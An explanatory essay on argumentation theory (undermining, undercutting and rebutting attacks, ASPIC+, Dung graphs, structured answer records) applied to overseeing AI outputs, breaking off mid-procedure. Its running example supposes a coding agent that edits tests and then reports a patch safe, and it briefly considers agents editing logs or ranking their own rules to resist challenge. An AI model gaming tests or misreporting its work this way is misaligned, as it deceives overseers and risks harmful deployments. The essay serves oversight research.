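# Structuring AI outputs so overseers can attack their premises or their conclusions

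## Three ways to attack an argument

Argumentation theory studies how reasons support a claim and how objections defeat it. Philosophers developed it to describe human reasoning, and since the 1980s computer scientists have turned parts of it into formal systems that a program can run. The theory divides an argument into the premises the arguer takes as given, the claim the arguer wants to establish, and the inference from the premises to the claim. This division may be useful for checking the work of artificial intelligence because it gives a critic specific parts of an argument to attack.

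The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. An overseer is the person or AI system that checks such output and can accept, reject or correct it.

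Overseers often can't check a system's work by redoing it and comparing answers, because the work is too long or they know too little. They have to object instead to some part of what the system wrote, and ordinary prose makes the parts hard to tell apart. One fluent paragraph can mix what the system observed, what it assumed, what rule of thumb it relied on and what it concluded. A reader may sense that something is wrong without being able to identify which part.

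For example, a coding agent might change a program and report, "This patch is safe to deploy, because all the tests pass." A patch is a change to a program, and the tests are short programs that run the code and check that it behaves as expected. The claim is that the patch is safe, and the premise is that all the tests pass. The inference step goes from passing tests to safety, using a rule the agent leaves unstated, that a patch is normally safe when all the tests pass.

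If the overseer finds in the log that the agent skipped the test run, the premise that the tests passed has no support, and the objection is an undermining attack. If the tests passed but the agent had edited them first, the premise is true but shows very little, since edited tests may pass whatever the patch does. That objection is an undercutting attack. If the overseer never looks at the tests, but tries the patch on a copy of the database and sees it delete records, the objection is a rebutting attack, which is an independent argument that the claim is false.

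### Pollock's red light

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting from rebutting in 1970, as Prakken and Horty recount in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. In his favourite example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red, but then it turns out that a red lamp is shining on it. Red and white things both look red under a red lamp, so the lamp takes away the reason for thinking the object is red, but it is no evidence that the object has some other colour.

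*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the general form. Let P be a defeasible reason for Q, meaning one that normally holds but has exceptions. A rebutting defeater is any reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would be true only if Q were true. The agent's argument assumes that the tests would pass only if the patch were safe. The agent's edits to the tests undercut that argument, because the edited tests might pass either way. Pollock observed that all work on defeasible reasoning had recognised rebutting defeaters, but some had overlooked undercutting ones.

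Rebuttals and undercuts also differ in whether the attacked argument counts against the attack. In Pollock's later overview, *Defeasible Reasoning*, an observer who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not. His testimony and the observed swans count against each other, so each rebuts the other. Then Simon, whom the observer trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert could be right by accident. It undercuts Herbert's testimony as evidence, and nothing in that testimony counts against Simon's remark. An AI system can therefore make some reply to a rebuttal by repeating its original argument, but it can't answer an undercut that way.

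Pollock had no category for undermining. Prakken and Horty explain that he wanted to know what a reasoner may infer from a consistent body of information, so he didn't consider attacks on the information itself. An overseer can't ignore such attacks, since the first thing in doubt may be whether the tests ran at all.

### Toulmin's two questions

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the inference step from the premises in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) by imagining someone questioning a claim. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe the exchange in their introduction to a volume of essays on Toulmin's model. The challenger first asks, "What have you got to go on?" The answer supplies the grounds. A challenger who accepts the grounds can still ask, "How do you get there?" The answer is the warrant, a general rule that allows this kind of conclusion to be drawn from this kind of grounds.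 In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone doubts the warrant, the person making the claim can cite the British Nationality Acts as its backing.

Toulmin also allowed for exceptions, which he called conditions of "rebuttal". The term can mislead, because he meant circumstances that set aside the warrant's authority, which is closer to what Pollock meant by undercutting. The match isn't exact, though. If neither of Harry's parents is British, the warrant no longer applies, but if Harry has changed his nationality, there is also a positive reason to think he is no longer a British subject.

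*Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) argues against treating the warrant as a premise the speaker forgot to mention. Searching for a missing premise assumes that there is one right answer, but many different rules could license the same step. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some legal thing, or only marijuana. Hitchcock thinks the critic should ask whether any such rule holds up, not which one the speaker had in mind. For the patch, an objection to one version of the rule may therefore leave a narrower version standing. If the agent edited only two of the tests, for example, the others could still provide some evidence.

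Hitchcock tried to tell grounds from warrants in 50 arguments, drawn at random from the books of a university library, and had no difficulty with 49 of them. That is good evidence that the distinction is real, although van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger had claimed in 1984 that nobody can make it in practice. But Hitchcock is an expert on the subject. Hitchcock and Verheij report that James Klumpp, who works in speech communication, finds that students have great difficulty distinguishing the two when they have to write each part out as a proposition. An overseer is more likely to resemble the students, which is a reason to have the AI system mark the grounds and warrants itself.

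### The definitions in ASPIC+

ASPIC+, a formal framework that grew out of a European Union research project, puts all three attacks into one system. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, begin with two distinctions. Strict rules guarantee their conclusion whenever their premises are true; defeasible rules only create a presumption in its favour. Ordinary premises are open to challenge, and axioms are not. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules one after another, so that the conclusion of one step can feed the next. Write Conc(A) for the conclusion of argument A, and −φ for the negation of a statement φ. Then:

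- A undermines B if Conc(A) = −φ, where φ is an ordinary premise of B.
- A undercuts B if Conc(A) = −n(r), where r is a defeasible rule that B uses and n(r) is the statement that r applies.
- A rebuts B if Conc(A) = −φ, where φ is the conclusion of a defeasible step anywhere in B.

Each defeasible rule r has a name, n(r), so that one argument can be about a rule used in another. For the patch, r is the rule for inferring safety from passing tests, and the discovery that the agent edited the tests supports −n(r). An attack in this sense is only a conflict between two arguments, and whether it succeeds can depend on their relative strength and on what else attacks them.

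Critics can't attack a strict step itself, only its premises. If John was in Holland Park this morning and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London, and anyone with evidence that he wasn't must reject one of the premises. A proof that uses only valid steps from agreed axioms therefore leaves a critic nothing to attack. The definitions assume that somebody has already settled which rules are strict. A language model can present a step as a deduction when it isn't one, so an overseer has to check the step before treating it as immune to attack.

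Modgil and Prakken's continuation of the Holland Park story shows that the type of attack depends on how an argument is written down. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. While "John was in Holland Park" is a premise with no support, Jan's testimony undermines it. The speakers then add that they were jogging in the park and saw John there. This makes the statement an intermediate conclusion, so the same testimony now rebuts it. (It later emerges that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts the testimony, since the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth does not cover witnesses with a reason to lie.) The same applies to the patch. If the agent had written "all the tests pass, because the summary page is green", proof that no test ran would rebut an intermediate conclusion instead of undermining a premise, but would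 do the same damage. These labels should not carry too much weight when the boundary between premise and conclusion depends on how much the agent chose to spell out.

### Two meanings of "undercut"

The literature uses "undercut" in two incompatible senses. For Besnard and Hunter (2008), in *Logical Argumentation*, an argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, in which Φ is a consistent set of premises, none redundant, that entails the claim α in classical logic. Because every step is deductive, an opponent cannot attack the inference from the premises to the claim. An undercut is then an argument whose conclusion denies one or more of the premises taken together, ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ). In their example, the press may discuss Simon Jones's private life because he is a Member of Parliament, and the undercut is that he has just resigned. In ASPIC+, this kind of attack would count as undermining. Besnard and Hunter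 warn that some authors use the word "undercut" differently.

| Objection to the patch | ASPIC+ | Pollock | Besnard and Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the test run | undermining | no category | undercut |
| The agent edited the tests | undercutting | undercutting defeater | undercut, against the added premise "if all the tests pass, the patch is safe" |
| The patch deleted records in a trial run | rebutting | rebutting defeater | rebuttal |

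The choice of system matters for the row about edited tests. Classical logic has no defeasible rules, so the agent's rule of thumb has to become a premise, and the objection becomes a denial of that premise. Supporters value this approach because classical logic is well understood. Prakken and Horty find it unnatural. For example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These statements can all be true, and a person can accept that Quakers are normally pacifists without concluding that Nixon was one.

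The overseer of the patch is in the same position. Objecting that the agent edited the tests means claiming that this case is an exception to the rule that passing tests are normally a good sign. Denying the rule itself would cast doubt on every patch the agent ever wrote. ASPIC+ distinguishes claiming an exception from denying the rule, and its terms are in current use. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) adopts the same three attacks for software agents that must weigh one household member's interests against another's. From here on, "undermining", "undercutting" and "rebutting" have their ASPIC+ meanings, and the choice between attacking premises and attacking conclusions becomes a choice among three targets.

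### What each attack asks of an overseer

Undermining an argument requires a fact about one of its premises. For example, an overseer can check a log to see whether the tests ran without understanding the patch. Undercutting requires knowing when a kind of evidence fails. The overseer has to know that agents sometimes edit tests and remember to check for it, but this knowledge applies to other patches too, much as Simon needed to know about Herbert and nothing about swans. Rebutting requires independent evidence about the answer, which is often what an overseer has least of, since someone with plenty of it would hardly need the agent's argument. However, an overseer can rebut a conclusion without understanding the agent's reasoning, for example by seeing that the records are gone.

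After a successful undermining or undercutting attack, the patch may still be safe, so it makes sense to run the tests, or to restore the original tests and run those. After a rebuttal, the overseer has two arguments with opposite conclusions and knows that something is wrong, but not what.

This becomes awkward when the AI system presents its reasoning as a chain of deductions, because ASPIC+ does not allow rebuttals of strictly derived conclusions. D'Agostino and Modgil (2024), in *Extending Dialectical Classical Logic Argumentation with Unrestricted Rebut and Occam Razor Defeats*, allow such rebuttals in a different system and prove that the accepted conclusions remain consistent with one another. Many overseers will resemble the critic they have in mind, who can argue against the conclusion but is "uncertain as to which of your premises" to challenge.

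### Modgil's proposal

Sanjay Modgil of King's College London, one of the developers of ASPIC+, carried these ideas into AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. His 2018 position paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, starts from a doubt about systems that learn values by watching what people do. People do not always behave ethically, and they are often unsure what the ethical course would be. Modgil therefore wants humans and AI systems to settle such questions together, in dialogues where each side can attack the other's arguments and a formal system keeps track of which claims are winning. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, is a close relative.)

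The psychological support comes from Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. People reasoning alone tend to collect support for what they already believe, and they reason better when others can object. But Modgil, in reporting this benefit, assumes that the participants share an interest in the truth or in the right decision. An overseer can't assume this of an AI system, especially one that has edited its own tests.

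The paper reports no trial of such a dialogue between people and AI. It names the weak language processing of the time as a key obstacle, much of which language models have since removed. In 2024, D'Agostino and Modgil again described such dialogue as a goal for the formal work. Modgil was writing about hard ethical choices, where the parties may never agree on the right answer, but an experimenter can check whether a patch deletes records.

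## How a formal system turns attacks into a verdict

An objection to the patch does not settle whether to accept the patch, because the agent may answer the objection and the overseer may reply to that answer. The overseer has to weigh all of these arguments together. To do this, ASPIC+ and similar systems first work out which arguments defeat which and represent the result as a graph. They then apply a fixed rule to the graph to determine which arguments to accept.

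### Dung's graph

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced such graphs, called argumentation frameworks, in 1995. A framework is a pair ⟨Args, Def⟩, where Args is a set of arguments and Def is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y) in which X defeats Y. The content of the arguments doesn't matter at this stage.

Baroni, Cerutti and Giacomin give the standard definitions in *On Polymorphic Attacks in the ASPIC+ and ASPICR Formalisms*. A set of arguments S defends an argument X, and X is acceptable with respect to S, if for each argument that defeats X, some member of S defeats it. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension, the set of arguments that the grounded semantics accepts, is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until a round adds nothing. F(∅) contains the arguments that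 nothing defeats, and the next round adds the arguments they defend.

The same result comes from a labelling procedure that is easier to follow by hand:

1. Label an argument "in" if every argument that defeats it is already "out". In the first round, this covers only the arguments that nothing defeats.
2. Label an argument "out" if at least one "in" argument defeats it.
3. Repeat these two steps until nothing changes.
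4. Label whatever remains "undecided".

Suppose C defeats B and B defeats A. Nothing defeats C, so C is in and B is out. With B out, A is back in, which is called reinstatement. If two arguments defeat each other and nothing else bears on them, both remain undecided, because neither can be labeled until the other is.

Other rules accept more arguments. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that contains no internal defeats, defends all its members and is as large as possible, and one graph can have several. Suppose the patched program crashed in a trial, which suggests that the patch is unsafe. One engineer blames a network outage, another blames a full disk, and each rejects the other's explanation. Either explanation would clear the patch, so each preferred extension contains one of the explanations and the argument that the patch is safe. The grounded semantics leaves all these arguments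 undecided because the two explanations defeat each other and nothing settles which is right. It can therefore fail to accept a conclusion that holds whichever engineer is right. But it never accepts an argument that depends on one side of an unresolved conflict, and for an overseer, delaying a safe patch is usually a smaller mistake than deploying a harmful one.

### From attacks to defeats in ASPIC+

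ASPIC+ supplies the arguments and defeats that Dung left unexplained. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, lists the parts of a complete theory. For the patch they could be:

- A language L, with statements such as t ("all the tests pass"), s ("the patch is safe") and e ("the agent edited the tests"), together with a record of which statements conflict.
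- Strict rules, written with →, and defeasible rules, written with ⇒. The agent's rule is r₁: t ⇒ s.
- Names for the defeasible rules. The overseer can use n(r₁) to add r₂: e ⇒ −n(r₁).
- A knowledge base, divided into axioms (Kₙ), which are immune to attack, and ordinary premises (Kₚ), which here include both t and e.
- A preference ordering, which ranks some arguments as stronger than others.

An argument contains all the smaller arguments from which it is built, and an attack on one of these sub-arguments is an attack on the whole. Write Sub(Y) for the sub-arguments of Y, including Y itself. With the conditions for defeat added, the three attacks are:

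| Attack by X on Y | Condition | When the attack is a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | Conc(X) = −φ, where φ is a premise of Y and belongs to Kₚ | X is not weaker than φ |
| Rebutting | Conc(X) = −φ, where some Y′ in Sub(Y) concludes φ by a defeasible rule | X is not weaker than Y′ |
| Undercutting | Conc(X) = −n(r), where r is the last rule of some Y′ in Sub(Y) and is defeasible | Always |

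The system compares the attacker with the part it attacks, and not with the whole argument. (There is one complication. Some conflicts run in only one direction, as when an argument assumes that nobody has reported a fault and then somebody reports one. Underminings and rebuttals of this kind also succeed whatever the preferences.)

Preferences don't affect undercuts, because an undercut and its target don't give competing answers to the same question. If passing tests suggest that the patch is safe and a trial run suggests that it isn't, it makes sense to ask which is the better evidence. But if the objection is that the agent edited the tests, the usual reliability of passing tests doesn't matter, because this case is claimed to be an exception.

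People seem to judge the two conflicts much as the formal system does. In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume showed 27 undergraduates pairs of arguments and asked them to accept each argument, reject it or leave it undecided. When one argument said that the other's source was untrustworthy (an undercut), 77% of answers accepted the critic's argument and rejected the other. When the two arguments simply reached opposite conclusions (a rebuttal), 65% of answers left both undecided. Fourteen experts in argumentation theory, who marked the attacks themselves, gave the expected answer 65% of the time for undercuts and 86% for rebuttals. The students had already seen worked examples of one-way and mutual conflicts, so the study can't show that people would draw the distinction unprompted.

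Participants agreed less about what makes one argument stronger than another. When two arguments reached opposite conclusions and one cited newer research, 56% of the students' answers favored the argument with the newer research, but 57% of the experts' answers treated the conflict as mutual. An overseer and an AI system could disagree about preferences between arguments in the same way, and ASPIC+ takes those preferences as given.

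### The patch, one argument at a time

Let A be the agent's argument that the patch is safe because the tests pass. Let B be the overseer's argument that the rule from passing tests to safety does not apply because the agent edited the tests. Nothing defeats B, so B is in and A is out. The claim that the patch is safe has lost its only support, but there is no argument that the patch is unsafe.

The agent then makes argument C by pointing to a version log, which records every change to the files and shows no edits to the tests. If both sides accept the log as an axiom, and accept as a strict rule that a test file with no recorded edits has not changed, C undermines B and nothing can attack C. B is then out, and A is in again.

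That result depends on treating the log as fixed. An agent that can edit tests may also be able to edit a log, so an overseer might treat the log as an ordinary premise and the inference from it as a defeasible rule. In ASPIC+, the premise "the agent edited the tests" is itself an argument, and it now rebuts C while C undermines it. Without a preference between them, both are undecided, and so are B and A. The agent's reply can therefore be either fully accepted or left undecided, depending on how the overseer classifies the log.

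Let D be the argument that the patch is unsafe because it deleted records in a trial run. D and A rebut each other.

| Arguments present | Labels | "The patch is safe" | "The patch is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B in, A out | not accepted | no argument for it |
| A, B and C (log fixed) | C in, B out, A in | accepted | no argument for it |
| A and D, no preference | both undecided | undecided | undecided |
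| A and D, D stronger | D in, A out | not accepted | accepted |
| A and D, A stronger | A in, D out | accepted | not accepted |
| A, B and D, A stronger than D | B in, A out, D in | not accepted | accepted |

In the last row, the overseer's evidence from the trial run is too weak to defeat the agent's argument by itself. B removes the agent's argument without supporting any conclusion about whether the patch is safe, and this reinstates D. An undercut can therefore help establish the opposite conclusion if there is a separate argument for it.

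An overseer may not know how to rank A and D. Yuste-Ginel works through this kind of conflict and finds that the four possible states of the ranking give only three graphs, because A and D defeat each other both when they are ranked as equal and when they are not ranked. In every graph, at least one of them defeats the other, so uncertainty about the strength of two contradictory arguments never removes the contradiction.

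### Where an argument's strength comes from

Overseers will rarely rank whole arguments directly and are more likely to rank the rules, so the system needs a way to derive a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. Caminada, Modgil and Oren define the two usual ways in *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in the two arguments, while the weakest-link principle compares all their defeasible rules. Each principle has two versions. In the elitist version, one argument is weaker than another if at least one of its rules is weaker than every rule in the other. In the democratic version, it is weaker if each of its rules is weaker than some rule in the other.

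These choices can reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent infers from a green summary page that the tests passed, and then infers safety from the passing tests. The overseer gives the first rule strength 1, the second strength 3, and the rule behind D, which infers danger from deleted records, strength 2. The overseer treats the observations as facts.

Last link compares 3 against 2, so the agent's argument wins. Under elitist weakest link, the agent's rule of strength 1 is weaker than everything in D, so D wins. Under democratic weakest link, D's only rule is weaker than the agent's rule of strength 3, so the agent wins despite the doubtful step about the summary page. Only the elitist weakest-link comparison gives the right result here for an overseer who worries about a guess early in a long chain of reasoning.

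The AI system under review should also not supply the ranking. If it could rank its own rules and premises highest, it would be safe from every rebuttal or undermining attack that depends on preferences, though undercuts would still work.

### When the last step is strict

ASPIC+ bans rebutting strictly derived conclusions, a restriction called restricted rebut. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) explains that this makes rebuttal asymmetric, since an argument that ends in a strict rule can rebut one that ends in a defeasible rule, but not the other way round.

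Caminada and colleagues object to restricted rebut with an example. John says that Bob will attend two conferences this year, because both have accepted his papers. Mary replies that he can't, because his budget covers only one foreign trip. John has inferred defeasibly that Bob will attend each conference, and then strictly that he will attend both. Mary has evidence only against "both", but under restricted rebut she can't attack that conclusion because John inferred it strictly. She has to say that Bob will attend the first conference and miss the second, or the reverse, though she doesn't know which. An overseer would be in Mary's position if the agent argued that each of two changes was safe, and therefore that both were safe together, but the program crashed only when the two ran together.

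ASPIC+ has a partial answer, because it normally requires strict rules to work in reverse as well. If attending each conference entails attending both, then attending one but not both entails missing the other. A program can therefore build both of Mary's possible replies automatically and leave the matter undecided. Caminada and colleagues find restricted rebut tolerable when a program computes everything from one knowledge base, but they object to it in dialogue, where people have to stand behind what they say.

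The worse problem for oversight is that the agent can choose the label. Suppose it presents the step from passing tests to safety as strict. B no longer works, because ASPIC+ allows undercuts only against defeasible rules, and D can't rebut the conclusion directly. The overseer can still reason backwards from the deleted records to the patch being unsafe, and from there to the tests not having passed. But if the tests did pass, this attacks the one part of the argument that is true. If the agent has also entered "the tests pass" as an axiom, the overseer has no attack left. The mistake is the label "strict", which no attack in ASPIC+ can target, so the overseer has to check it beforehand.

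ASPIC-, the system that Caminada and colleagues propose, uses unrestricted rebut, which lets critics rebut any conclusion whose derivation includes at least one defeasible step, even if the last step is strict. Mary can then deny that Bob will attend both. Unrestricted rebut doesn't help against an agent that labels every step strict and every premise an axiom.

Unrestricted rebut has a drawback, which Mary and John's dispute also shows. One set of arguments in the dispute contains the argument that Bob attends the first conference, the argument that he attends the second, and Mary's argument that he does not attend both. No member of this set defeats another, and each can defeat its own attackers, so the set is a preferred extension. The system would then accept three statements that can't all be true. Under the grounded semantics, all three stay undecided and the problem does not arise.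 Caminada and colleagues prove that conclusions remain consistent under that semantics if the preferences rank every pair of defeasible rules. *ABA+* (2016) points out that this guarantee can fail when the ranking is partial.

Cramer and Friese (2026) partly remove this limit in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*. Their framework records which arguments jointly support each strict conclusion. If the system rejects "Bob attends both" and accepts that he attends one, it must stop accepting that he attends the other, unless that would mean giving up a stronger argument for a weaker one. They prove that a version of the preferred semantics then gives consistent results while allowing both undercuts and unrestricted rebuttals. The framework still assumes a total ranking.

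In a 2018 experiment, Yu, Xu and Liao found that unrestricted rebut was closer than restricted rebut to how people evaluate arguments. This gives some support for using ASPIC- where overseers have to follow the dispute themselves. Matching human judgment doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, though, since people can misjudge arguments.

### A dispute in ordinary language

Few overseers will want to compute fixed points. Caminada and Uebis note in *An Implementation of Argument-Based Discussion using aspic-* that fixed-point definitions appeal to mathematicians but do not resemble how most people reason. Their program, ABDA, presents the grounded semantics as a discussion between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case. The opponent replies that an attacking argument can be the case. The proponent must then answer with an argument that defeats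 the reply, and the exchange continues in this way. The opponent concedes an argument once no challenge to it remains, and retracts a challenge after conceding an argument that defeats it.

When the arguments are A, B and C, the proponent opens with A, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent replies with C. The opponent cannot challenge C, so it concedes C, retracts B and concedes A. When the only arguments are A and D and neither is preferred, the proponent can answer D only by repeating A, and a proponent who repeats an argument loses. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension.

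*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) puts this game into plain English and demonstrates it on *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American court case about who owned a valuable baseball that one man had briefly caught and another had picked up. Its version of the case has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, which produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks. One rule supports the conclusion that Popov had full control of the ball, based on his testimony that he did. Another undercuts that rule, on the grounds that inconsistent testimony is unreliable and that Popov's was inconsistent. The interface writes "normally" for defeasible rules and "necessarily" for strict ones, so a reader can see which steps are presented as having no exceptions. Before suspending an assumption or changing a preference, users can see which conclusions would change.

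A language model answers questions about the case and translates users' plain-English additions into formal rules, but a conventional program determines which arguments win and computes the labels. A new rule takes effect only after the user has seen its formal version and approved it, though a careless user can still approve a bad translation. Users also need to know that "rejected" means that no argument for a statement is labelled "in" or "undecided". After the overseer shows that the agent edited the tests, ABDA-NL would therefore label "the patch is safe" as rejected, even with no evidence that the patch is unsafe. Bowers and colleagues describe how the tool works but do not report a trial of whether it helps users judge cases correctly.

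### Is undercutting too cheap?

The opponent seems to have the easier role in this game, because every defeasible rule has exceptions, an undercut succeeds however weak it is, and the opponent only has to show that something is possible. A critic could apparently answer any report with "that inference might fail here" and leave the overseer with nothing to accept.

But in these systems, a critic needs more than the mere possibility that a rule fails. A defeasible rule applies until someone derives the statement that it doesn't, so the burden of proof is on the critic. Others can then attack the premises and rules in the critic's argument. In the baseball case, the undercut relies on the principle that inconsistent testimony is unreliable, which ABDA-NL stores as an assumption. If a user suspends that assumption, the undercut is removed and the rule about Popov's testimony applies again.

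This reply depends on controls over what enters the knowledge base, because ASPIC+ does not require evidence for an ordinary premise. A critic with write access might enter "the agent edited the tests" with no support, or even −n(r₁) directly, and the system would treat either as a full undercut until someone attacked it. The burden of proof therefore has to come from a further rule about what counts as an objection, for example that each of its premises must cite a log or a document. Under such a rule, a critic would need to find evidence of the exception to make an undercut.

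Part of the objection still holds. Because the system ignores how strong arguments are, one doubtful report that tests were edited can defeat a very strong argument for safety. Systems that give arguments numerical strengths can limit the damage from a weak undercut. An overseer reviewing one patch may not mind the problem, since checking whether the test files changed takes little time. It would matter more if a rival AI system could produce hundreds of such reports, each with a citation that someone has to read.

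### What the arrows leave out

When ASPIC+ passes its results to Dung's graph, all defeats become the same kind of arrow. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) notes that an arrow may stand for a denied premise, a denied conclusion or a faulty inference. The labels are unaffected because the grounded semantics uses only the arrows, but an overseer who has to act on the labels needs to know which kind of attack each arrow represents. An arrow into the agent's argument could mean that the tests never ran, that the agent edited them, or that the patch deleted records, and each calls for a different next step.

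One arrow can also stand for several attacks. Baroni and colleagues call these attacks polymorphic and note that they can occur in ASPIC+. For example, an agent's report might take "the tests pass" as a premise in one place and infer it from the summary page in another. Proof that no test ran would then both undermine and rebut the report. If the agent fixed only one of the two passages, the arrow would remain, so the graph would not show the fix.

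The graph also doesn't show which arguments share a part. Suppose three of the agent's arguments rely on the premise that the tests pass, and the overseer is unsure whether they do. Either all three arguments are present or none is, but a plain graph with three uncertain arguments would also allow one to be absent while the other two were present. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove more generally that ASPIC+ with uncertain premises and rules can represent sets of possibilities that such graphs can't, unless the graphs carry extra conditions of the form "if this argument is present, so is that one".

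A tool can avoid most of these losses by keeping the structured arguments alongside the graph. ABDA-NL draws rebuttals and undercuts in different styles, and users can open any node to see how its conclusion was reached. But ASPIC- treats an assumption as a defeasible rule with no premises, so an attack on a premise counts as a rebuttal, and users can't tell from the arrow alone whether it targets a premise or the conclusion.

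## Writing an AI answer so that each part can be attacked

Before a program can label arguments "in" or "out", someone has to split the agent's report into premises, rules and claims. The agent wrote only, "This patch is safe to deploy, because all the tests pass." To undercut this argument, an overseer first has to guess which rule the agent relied on. The agent could save the overseer that work by giving its answer as a record, with a separate entry for each part that an objection might target.

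### What the record needs

The record should include the entries an overseer needs to make each of the three attacks. To rebut a claim, the overseer needs it stated precisely enough to be false. Each claim also needs its own number, because an objection may concern an intermediate conclusion. To undermine an argument, the overseer needs to know which premises each step uses and where each premise came from. To undercut a step, the overseer needs the rule that links its premises to its conclusion, preferably with the rule's known exceptions. The record also has to mark each step as strict or defeasible, so that the overseer can challenge a wrong label.

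For the patch, the record and some possible objections might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Objection it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The test summary page for this patch is green | The page is red (undermining) |
| Source of 1 | A saved copy of the page | The copy shows another program's page (undermining) |
| Claim 2, from 1 | All the tests pass | The log shows that no test ran (rebutting) |
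| Rule r₃, from 1 to 2 (defeasible) | A green page normally means that all the tests passed | See the exception below |
| Exception to r₃ | The page may show an earlier run | The page still shows yesterday's run (undercutting) |
| Claim 3, from 2 | The patch is safe, meaning that it will not crash the program or delete records | A trial run deleted records (rebutting) |
| Rule r₁, from 2 to 3 (defeasible) | A patch is normally safe when all the tests pass | See the exceptions below |
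| Exceptions to r₁ | Someone edited the tests; the tests do not run the changed code | The agent edited the tests (undercutting) |

The list of exceptions helps an overseer who doesn't know when passing tests can mislead. But the agent writes the list and may leave out the exception that applies. Overseers should therefore be able to add exceptions, and they should not treat an empty list as evidence that there are none.

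Bhattacharjee and Anand (2025), in *AKReF*, define a similar set of labels for arguments that people have already written. Their labels divide premises into axioms, ordinary premises and assumptions. An attack on an assumption always succeeds, whatever the preferences, which suggests a use for the source field. If the agent can't cite a source for a premise, it could have to enter the premise as an assumption, so that even weak counterevidence would defeat it. (AKReF also stores a ranking of the rules, which the record above leaves to the overseer.)

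Bhattacharjee and Anand's work also shows why the rule needs its own entry. Existing collections of annotated arguments mark statements and the relations between them, but not inference rules, so an annotator has nothing to attach an undercut to. They locate the rules by looking for words such as "therefore" and "because", which makes it possible to record undercuts.

### Asking for the structure or extracting it

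An overseer can either ask the agent to write the record or use another program to extract it from finished text. Asking the agent to write it may make the answer worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, became less accurate when they had to answer in a structured format, though recent closed models mostly did not. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the difference to how much spare capacity a model has. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 percentage points. Letting weaker models reason freely and fill in the format afterwards recovered 80–87% of their loss.

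These experiments used general data formats, and a record with rules and exceptions may be harder to produce. Still, they suggest that a strong agent can write one with little loss in performance, especially if it solves the problem first. The loss matters more if the overseer is a small model that has to write its objections in the same form.

Extraction works on existing text and doesn't interfere with the agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts the claims from a model's reasoning, then the rules that connect them, and then checks the claims. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) turns a chain of thought into a graph with different types of links. One step may follow from another, repeat it, supply background information or comment on the problem-solving process.

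The drawback is that an extracted record is somebody else's reading of the text. If the overseer shows that r₁ fails in this case, the agent can reply that it never relied on r₁. An agent that wrote the rule down itself can't easily make that reply, which is a good reason to prefer asking. Extraction could then serve as a check, by turning up steps in the reasoning that the record leaves out. (Neither method guarantees that the record describes what actually produced the answer.)

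### Premise-augmented reasoning chains

The best-tested part of such a record is the list of premises for each step. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add this list to solutions of mathematical problems. They call the result a PARC. Write s₁, s₂, … for the steps of a solution and Pᵢ for the premises of step sᵢ, which must be earlier steps. Let F(s | P) be 1 if one can verify s from P alone, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢ has to meet two conditions:

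- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1.
- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

Suppose a solution has four steps: (s₁) a shop sold 12 boxes of 8 pencils, (s₂) it therefore sold 86 pencils, (s₃) each pencil cost 50 cents, and (s₄) the shop therefore took $43. The premises of s₄ are s₂ and s₃. Step s₁ isn't a premise of s₄, because s₄ uses only the total number of pencils and the price of each.

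Twelve times eight is 96, so s₂ contains what Mukherjee and colleagues call a native error, a mistake in the step itself. Step s₄ is a correct calculation from a wrong number, which they call an accumulation error. The procedure for finding both kinds is:

1. For each step, show a language model the problem and the solution so far, and ask which earlier steps this one uses.
2. Show the model the step alone and ask whether it contains a mathematical error.
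3. Show the model the step with its premises and ask whether the two are logically consistent.
4. Follow the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, mark it as an accumulation error.

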